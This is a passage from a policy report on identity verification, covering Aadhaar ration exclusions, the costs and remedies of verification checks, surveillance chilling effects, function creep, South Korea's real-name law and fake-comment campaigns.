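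The fingerprint check on its own did not reduce theft, and it made life harder for genuine customers, especially vulnerable ones. The economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues reached the same conclusion from a smaller survey of 890 households in 32 villages, carried out in June 2017. Drèze explains in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that about 20% of the grain went missing before the check, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake. Much of the theft came from shopkeepers who gave real customers less than their share, which the check couldn't detect because a fingerprint doesn't show how much rice someone received.

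In July 2017 the state began using the digital records to cut deliveries to shops that should have had grain left over. Many shopkeepers had already disposed of that grain, so their customers went without. In the first month an additional 1.6 million people, 13% of beneficiaries in the areas that had started early, got no ration. The state suspended the policy within four months.

Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the reforms as a whole reduced corruption, but that 1.5 to 2 million genuine beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze disputes that corruption fell, arguing that shopkeepers briefly gave up grain they had taken earlier and that theft didn't fall for long. They agree that genuine beneficiaries were harmed and that the fingerprint check didn't work by itself.

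Drèze also describes a widow whose worn fingertips the machine can't read. Before the cut in deliveries, a shopkeeper might have given her rice anyway because it cost him nothing, but afterwards he would have had to pay for it himself. A stricter system can remove the informal kindness that had made up for its errors.

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards it considered fake, and cards not linked to Aadhaar were more likely to be cancelled. Researchers checked a sample of 3,901 cards, of which the state had cancelled 213. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that only 26 of the 213 were fake, so 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, a higher share than in the worked example. The unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families.

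In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died after her family lost its ration card. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled it because the family hadn't linked it to Aadhaar. Activists blamed her death on hunger, and the government blamed malaria.

### Whom the alternatives leave out

| Method | What a person needs | Who is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record check | A long commercial history | The young, migrants, people who use cash |
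| Smartphone wallet | A suitable phone and a state document | People without papers, many old and poor people |
| Iris scan | A trip to a scanner and a readable eye | People in remote places, some people with eye disease |
| Vouching | Contacts who are already members | Newcomers, isolated people, people who have fled their homes |
| Visit to an office | Transport, time and usually a document | Rural and disabled people, carers |

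Smartphone wallets could help someone with a passport and no credit history, since a signed document works as well for an 18-year-old as for a 60-year-old. But far fewer people have a digital ID than a paper one. The World Bank counts 2.9 billion people without access to a digital ID that works online. In the surveyed countries that have such a system, only about 32% of adults have a digital ID, ranging from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey.

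Iris scans can work for people who own neither a phone nor an identity document, and some refugee camps use them to hand out food and cash. In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers accept that advantage but suggest that a simple code might work well enough. The scans also create a database, and whoever obtains it may be a danger to the people in it.

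Vouching can work for people without identity documents, but it fails those who know few members, as some BrightID users found. It is especially unsuitable for a woman hiding from her partner, because the people who could vouch for her may also know him.

An office visit requires no phone or credit file, but the office may be too far away. CBPP's *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits* calculates that in 35 states, more than 10% of older people live more than a 45-mile round trip from their nearest Social Security office.

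People with thin records often find selfie checks easier to pass than checks against commercial databases. A young or poor person with a licence and a phone can pass a selfie check without ever having had a loan. Biometric Update's *Governments use of digital verification must ensure equal access to services* describes a report that argues face checks aren't biased by income and can narrow the gap in access, especially when combined with video interviews. The results for Dingo show that face checks can still be biased by race. But if deepfakes lead verifiers to replace selfie checks with record checks, the people who lose most will be those who have an identity document but few other records.

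### Remedies and what they cost in security

Most remedies give a refused person a second way to pass, which a fraudster can also try. In the worked example, the review cleared about 28,500 genuine people and 475 fraudsters, or 60 genuine people for each fraudster. This nearly doubled the number of fraudsters who got through, from 500 to 975. That is almost certainly a good trade for a monthly food ration, but it may not be for a large loan, where each fraud costs more.

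A human referee can replace missing paperwork. NIST's standard allows trained staff to judge unusual cases and people such as social workers to vouch for applicants. A shelter could confirm a woman's three-month stay without giving her address to a database. But a referee can lie, take a bribe or fall for a cloned voice. An agency can limit the damage by meeting referees in person and capping how many people each one may vouch for. Reviews also take staff time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 45,000 flagged applicants in the example would take about 7,500 hours, or more than four people working full-time for a year.

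Phone lines, paper forms and offices serve people who can't use an app. The phone is the weakest of these, because the person answering hears only a voice and a few facts that may have leaked. Offices are harder to cheat in bulk but expensive to run. Mobile teams can shorten the trip to an office, and the Social Security Administration has sent some to remote parts of Alaska, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026). The agency also planned to let Alaskans replace lost Social Security cards online. About 15,000 Alaskans need a new card each year, and many travel a long way for it.

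Accepting several kinds of proof is a cheaper way to reduce wrongful refusals. Suppose each of two checks wrongly refuses 9% of genuine people and lets 2% of forgers through. If passing either one is enough and the checks are independent, the share of genuine people refused falls to 0.8% and the share of forgers who get through rises to about 4%. The real gain will be smaller, since a person with no passport often has no credit file either. The choice of proofs matters more than their number. A landlord's letter or a school record helps people with thin records, while a second credit agency barely helps them. These documents are easy to forge with AI, so the verifier would need to phone the landlord or school on a number it found itself.

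Appeals can correct unforeseen mistakes, but only if people know that they failed the check and why. Companies keep their explanations vague because fraudsters can learn from them too. Companies also collect sensitive documents during appeals, and the Discord leak came from a store of such documents. Deleting them once a case is closed would remove most of that risk.

A verifier can also limit what someone can do instead of refusing them. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, a service at the lowest level of checking may show people some of their own information but can't pay them until staff complete an offline or manual step. The document also requires US agencies to consider, for each group of users, the harm an identity check does as well as the fraud it prevents. It calls on them to track how users fare and offer a clear way to correct mistakes. By that standard, Social Security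 would have had to justify sending 3.4 million more people to an office for tasks such as getting a tax form.

### When weak checks hurt poor people

Looser checks can also harm poor people, who are often the victims of identity theft and can least afford the loss. A pensioner whose monthly payment goes to a thief's account may be unable to pay the rent. Children in care and people in institutions are easy targets because nobody is watching their credit files. In India, too, it was cardholders who lost grain to corruption.

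There is a good argument for strict checks on changes to bank details. Leland Dudek, who had recently run the Social Security Administration, replied to GovExec's report that the agency had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days, by phone and online, in transactions involving bank details. At that rate it would stop about 240,000 a year, against 1.9 million extra office visits, or about eight visits for each attempt stopped. Many pensioners might accept that to protect their income.

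The true ratio is probably worse. Biometric Update gives a similar number for suspicious calls flagged in about a month, and reports that most of the callers never called back. Some were surely thieves, but a confused pensioner who gave up would look the same in the data. GovExec also reports that bank-detail fraud by phone amounts to less than 0.0003% of all benefits. Still, the case for the PIN is far stronger for bank-detail changes than it was for address changes, where CBPP found no publicly documented problem.

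The argument is weaker for checks on new applicants, because a bank that refuses a newcomer mostly protects itself. Refusal also protects people whose names a thief might use, but a record check does this poorly because a thief with stolen details matches the victim's record.

Identity theft can also leave the victim with a record that fails the checks. If a thief has used her details to apply for a dozen cards from another city, her file may show strange addresses and an "excessive" number of searches, which LexisNexis treats as a serious warning sign. The next check may then flag her as the fraudster. FedScoop's *SSA to tighten up service to identity theft victims under new law* (2026) describes an American law, signed in October 2026, that gives people with compromised Social Security numbers a single point of contact at the Social Security Administration. That should help her sort out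 her benefits, but she will probably still have to dispute the false entries with each credit agency and data broker herself.

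## Long-run effects on freedom

Identity checks create records even of people who pass them. Over the years, those records may change what people are willing to say, whom they trust, and how easily a government or company can punish them. Researchers have studied these effects mostly under mass state surveillance. Identity checks by banks and websites are milder, so only part of that evidence applies to them.

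### Saying less when someone may be watching

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear that others will hold it against them. It is hard to measure, since nobody records the searches that people decided not to make. Researchers got an opportunity to measure it in June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency collected from internet users.

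*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compares monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles before and after the Snowden leak. The articles covered topics that the US government associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs. Views dropped immediately by more than 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, so the leak might explain roughly 10 percentage points of the drop. An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%.

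Penney also found that views of the articles, which had been growing by about 41,000 a month, then shrank by about 26,000 a month. This is weaker evidence. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, the Signpost, notes that Penney counted only desktop views. His total for all of Wikipedia covered every kind of device, so readers who switched to phones would lower the count for the terrorism articles without lowering the total. A gradual switch could explain much of the downward trend, but would less easily explain a sudden drop. Penney also had no true control group, and his data end in August 2014, so they can't show whether the effect lasted.

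Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles on sensitive topics over six weeks in 2023. For each article, they randomly assigned participants to read a version that mentioned the collection of personal data or one that did not. One version of an article about abortion bans, for example, described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone would use the data against them.

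After reading articles about data collection, participants felt less comfortable sharing an opinion online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching for the topic fell by 13%, and their odds of feeling comfortable answering a personal question about it fell by 23%. These effects are small, but the articles raised participants' sense of being watched only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5, because most already felt watched. Participants who read more of the articles weren't reliably less comfortable overall. That could mean the effect fades quickly, but most people read a similar number, so the comparison was a weak test.

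The effect is also modest where people have more to fear. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the state monitors internet traffic and people must show ID to register a SIM card. Reminding them that the government could see what they did online made them 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive political questions. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who didn't, so the reminder mostly affected the better informed. Another group read that encryption protected their answers, but they were no more open than people who hadn't read this. If that holds more widely, a private credential won't make people speak freely until they believe it is private.

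Studies disagree about how Hong Kong's 2020 national security law affected political speech online. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites research showing that Twitter users there deleted accounts, removed old posts and avoided politics. Festic and colleagues list a survey of 504 residents that found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy and engaging more. Both findings could be right if people moved their conversations to places where fewer strangers could see them.

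According to Chen's *Book review* (2026) of his 2025 book on the subject, Penney now doubts that people calculate their risk of punishment, and thinks instead that being watched makes them conform to what others seem to expect. He predicts the strongest effect where the threat is personal, which matters for identity checks because a passport photograph ties a page view to a name. None of these studies tested what people stop reading or writing when a website asks for their passport, so the size of that effect is unknown.

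### Lasting distrust in East Germany

The best evidence on surveillance over decades comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, relied on ordinary people who secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s these informers made up about 1% of the population. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether places with more informers still differed after the regime fell.

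The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, so a simple comparison of counties could mislead. The researchers instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy, but the districts couldn't make laws, so people in both counties otherwise lived under much the same rules. In the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed, such neighbours didn't differ systematically in voter turnout, unemployment or religion.

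In parts of East Germany where the density of informers was one standard deviation higher, trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower more than a decade after reunification. A drop of that size would move a person from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile. People in those areas also earned €84 a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. The version Lichter and colleagues published in 2021 likewise reports lasting losses of trust in people and institutions.

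Surveillance can do damage that outlives the regime behind it by many years. But East Germany's Stasi is a poor guide to the effects of surveillance by banks and data brokers. The Stasi turned people's friends against them and could ruin careers or put people in prison. Someone rejected because of a fraud score may come to distrust the bank, but has no reason to suspect a neighbour. If identity data does lasting harm to trust, it will more likely be to trust in companies and government than in other people, and nobody has measured that over decades.

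### Old identity data, new uses

Function creep, the use of data for purposes beyond the original one, is much better documented. The US government created the Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings. From 1946 to 1972 it printed on the cards that they were not for identification, but the number became the country's main identifier.

Driving licence photographs are a similar case. Americans pose for them in order to drive, but many states later let the police search them with face recognition software. In *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), researchers at Georgetown University estimated that the police could search the faces of 117 million American adults with this software, largely because at least 26 states allowed such searches of licence photographs. Most of those adults had never been arrested, and no state had sought their agreement through a new law.

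Singapore's contact-tracing program shows that an explicit promise may not prevent a government from using data for new purposes, and that public reaction can limit such use. In 2020 the government launched TraceTogether, an app and token that recorded who had been near whom, and said it would use the data only to trace Covid-19 infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and already had in a murder case. After an outcry, parliament restricted police use to seven kinds of serious crime. The government later shut the system down and deleted almost all the data.

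New uses of identity data aren't always bad, and many Singaporeans presumably wanted the police to solve the murder. But people who submit a face scan or a passport can't weigh uses nobody has thought of yet. Any large store of identity data is likely to attract such uses, whether a company built it to counter deepfakes or for some older reason.

### When an issuer can shut someone out

If most websites require a credential from the same issuer, that issuer can refuse or cancel the credential and stop a person from banking, posting, applying for jobs and buying tickets online all at once, whereas a user banned by a single website can go elsewhere.

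In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a pandemic health check to obstruct a protest. People needed a green code on their phones to enter buildings or use public transport, and a red one meant quarantine. When customers of several rural banks planned to protest in the city because they couldn't withdraw their savings, officials turned the codes of 1,317 of them red, though they posed no health risk. Every station and hotel was already checking codes, so officials could restrict the customers' movements without arresting them. The authorities later punished five officials.

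Democracies have this power too, mostly through banks. In February 2022 the Canadian government invoked emergency powers against truck drivers who were blocking central Ottawa, and banks froze about 200 accounts without a court order. The freeze lasted days. A federal court offered some protection by ruling that the government had not been justified in using those powers, but the ruling came almost two years later, in 2024.

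Cryptography protects people less against exclusion than against tracing. An issuer that can't see where Amina uses her credential can still refuse to renew it. Credentials that expire every few months are harder to sell, but each renewal gives the issuer another chance to refuse. If the only issuer in a country of 50 million wrongly cancelled one credential in 10,000 each year, 5,000 people a year would lose access to most of the internet. Having several issuers, as Adler and colleagues recommend, limits the power to exclude people only if the issuers are independent, since a government could order every issuer on its territory to drop the same person.

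### Could oppressive rule become permanent?

Some writers on the long-term future worry that surveillance could help a totalitarian government last indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*. Totalitarian rule ended in Nazi Germany when foreign armies destroyed the regime, and in the Soviet Union and China after new leaders came to power who believed less in the system, partly because they could see that freer countries were richer. Caplan reasoned that a regime might last indefinitely if it could screen out disloyal successors and if no freer countries remained for comparison. Better surveillance would help it find doubters before they rose to power. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%, which he described as guesswork.

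Every past dictatorship depended on many soldiers, officials and informers, who could refuse, defect or die. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. Software can be copied exactly and checked for changes, so its goals need not drift from one generation to the next as people's do. They conclude that a dominant institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Their argument assumes that AI can replace people in nearly every role, that its builders know how to make it loyal, and that the institution has no serious rival.

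Identity checks are a small part of how a society could become permanently oppressive, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the links between the two than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Checks leave lasting records tied to names | Well documented |
| People who feel watched say less | Supported, though the effects are mostly small and short-term |
| Governments find new uses for identity data | Well documented, including in democracies |
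| Governments use checks to shut critics out | Documented under authoritarian rule, rare in democracies |
| AI replaces the informers and officials a regime needs | Plausible for reading messages and spotting patterns, conjecture for the rest |
| The regime can never fall | Conjecture |

East Germany was a dictatorship before it had its network of informers, and China's government was authoritarian long before it introduced its network identity. There is no well-known case of identity checks leading a democracy into dictatorship. The more realistic danger is that an elected government builds an identity-checking system for harmless reasons and a later government that wants to stay in power inherits it. That government would immediately have a surveillance capacity that took the Stasi decades to build.

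In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have used it, and punishing them afterwards would not have helped.

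Bostrom concludes that if a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it is possible, only a civilisation that can stop nearly everyone from using it would survive. That could require extremely close policing. He describes a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear, with software scanning the recordings for signs of danger, and estimates that it would cost less than 1% of the world's output. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he accepts that it could make tyranny much easier. His claim is conditional, and nobody knows whether such a technology is possible.

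Even if Bostrom is right, his argument does little to justify the checks in this report. A passport scan at a social network wouldn't show what someone was making in a basement. His argument does support strict checks on the few buyers of dangerous things, which would leave everyone else alone. For example, companies that sell custom-made DNA often screen the laboratories that order it already.

### South Korea's real-name rule

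South Korea offers a rare test of whether a country can drop online identity checks after adopting them. In July 2007, after several notorious cases of online abuse, it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted. In 2009 it extended the rule to every site with more than 100,000 visitors a day. People could still post under a nickname, but the site's operator had to know who they were, usually from the resident registration number that the state gives every citizen. Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than comply.

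South Korea's real-name rule did little to reduce abuse. According to the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of all comments to 13.0% in the year after the rule took effect. Daegon Cho and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a larger effect on a Korean discussion site, where swearing and insults fell by as much as 30% overall. But the drop came mainly from people who rarely commented, and the most frequent commenters hardly changed their behavior. Heavy commenters may not care who knows their names, or may assume nobody will look them up.

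In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. Korean websites had collected resident registration numbers before the 2007 real-name law, so the law wasn't the only reason they held them, but it required sites to verify people and gave them a reason to keep the data.

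In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule, which had been in force for five years. It found that illegal posts had not dropped meaningfully and that users had moved to foreign sites. It also held that the rule discouraged people from speaking and put their data at risk.

Other identity checks remained after the court struck down the law. News sites had to verify people who commented during election campaigns until 2021, when the court struck down that rule too. Koreans still show ID to get a phone number, and the phone companies then confirm their identity when they sign up for other services or view adult material. In 2012 the government barred most websites from collecting resident registration numbers. Verification firms can instead give a website two codes for each person. One is specific to that site, much like the pseudonyms in a personhood credential,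 and the other is the same at every site, so companies that hold it can match their records about a person.

The stolen data was the hardest part to undo, because repealing a law stops new collection but doesn't recover the copies criminals already have. Citizens couldn't change their resident registration numbers until 2017, when a new law let them apply to do so if a leak had harmed them or might harm them.

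South Korea's independent courts, and the foreign websites people could turn to, made it easier to reverse the law. The law was also visible, so a court could strike it down. When thousands of companies separately adopt a practice, such as scoring how visitors type, there is no single rule for a court to strike down.

### What fake crowds do to freedom

An internet without identity checks might not stay free. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites, and received 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The four million or so genuine comments had almost no chance of being heard. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, submitted 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of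 real people who had never agreed to it. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal sent more than 7.7 million from invented people.

That was before language models, and many of the fakes could be identified because they repeated the same text. Software can now write every comment differently. If the commission had accepted only one comment per personhood credential, the student would have needed 7.7 million credentials, which would have cost about $231 million at the $30 that traders once paid for a World account.

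Governments use fake crowds too. In a 2017 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to change the subject when people are angry. Flooding a conversation achieves much of what censorship does while provoking people less. Ferrara warns that AI could let authoritarian governments manufacture "public consensus" at will, and that people who can't tell what is real may either believe convincing fakes or believe nothing. When people believe nothing, the powerful can dismiss genuine evidence of what they have done.

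People who don't believe strangers still have to rely on someone, and large institutions are the easiest choice. A national newspaper or government website can keep readers' trust despite many fakes because they know its name, while an unknown witness with a phone video lacks that advantage. When AI made cover letters easy to write, employers on Freelancer.com similarly relied more on established reputations. The same shift in politics would reduce the influence of newcomers and dissidents, whom anonymity is supposed to protect.

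Anonymous speech depends on readers believing that a real person is behind it. If a factory worker posts anonymously about unsafe machines and readers assume she is software, she loses her audience. She could regain it by proving that she is a person without revealing who she is. On this view, doing nothing about forgery also reduces people's freedom, and the important choice is between kinds of verification.

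### Three futures compared

Three arrangements could follow from here. In practice they will mix, since a website can ask for a credential and still profile its visitors.

| | Who can trace a person | Who can shut a person out | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling by default | Websites, data brokers, fraud-scoring firms, and any authority that can demand or buy their records | Any company that acts on a bad score, often without explaining it | New collection, but not copies that others have bought or stolen |
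| One state or company credential | The issuer and the websites together, unless the design prevents it | The issuer, from nearly everything at once | The whole scheme, while other ways to prove oneself still exist |
| Several unlinkable credentials | Nobody through the credential, though device fingerprints may still give people away | Each website from its own service, and no issuer alone | A person's choice of issuer, at any time |

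Profiling spreads power among many companies, so no single official can cut a person off from every service. But it leaves the largest data trail, and nobody votes on it. A person who loses a bank account because of it may never find out which record to correct. It also needs the least planning, because the firms and data already exist.

A single credential could be much more private than profiling if its proofs reveal nothing that an issuer could match to a person. Its weakness is that everyone comes to depend on one system. Voters can see the credential and object, as Britons did when nearly three million signed the petition against digital ID. After ten years, though, shops, banks and employers might have stopped accepting any other proof, and abolishing the credential would lock out the people it was meant to serve. A government that controlled the issuer could also change the design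 through a software update and begin tracing people who had joined when tracing was impossible.

A system with several unlinkable credentials protects best against tracing and exclusion, and it reduces the loss of separate pseudonyms. But if most websites accepted only the most common credential, the others could fall out of use without anyone deciding on a single credential. Requiring large services to accept any issuer that meets a public standard would help prevent this.

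Profiling, traceable credentials and unlinkable credentials also differ in what a bad government could learn from them after coming to power. Suppose a woman joins a forum for critics of the police in 2027, and the country's politics change 20 years later. Under profiling, a data broker's old records might link her phone to the forum. With a traceable credential, the issuer's list and the forum's logs would together link her to it. With an unlinkable credential, the forum would hold only a code, and the new government could not learn her name from the forum or any issuer unless she had left some other trace.
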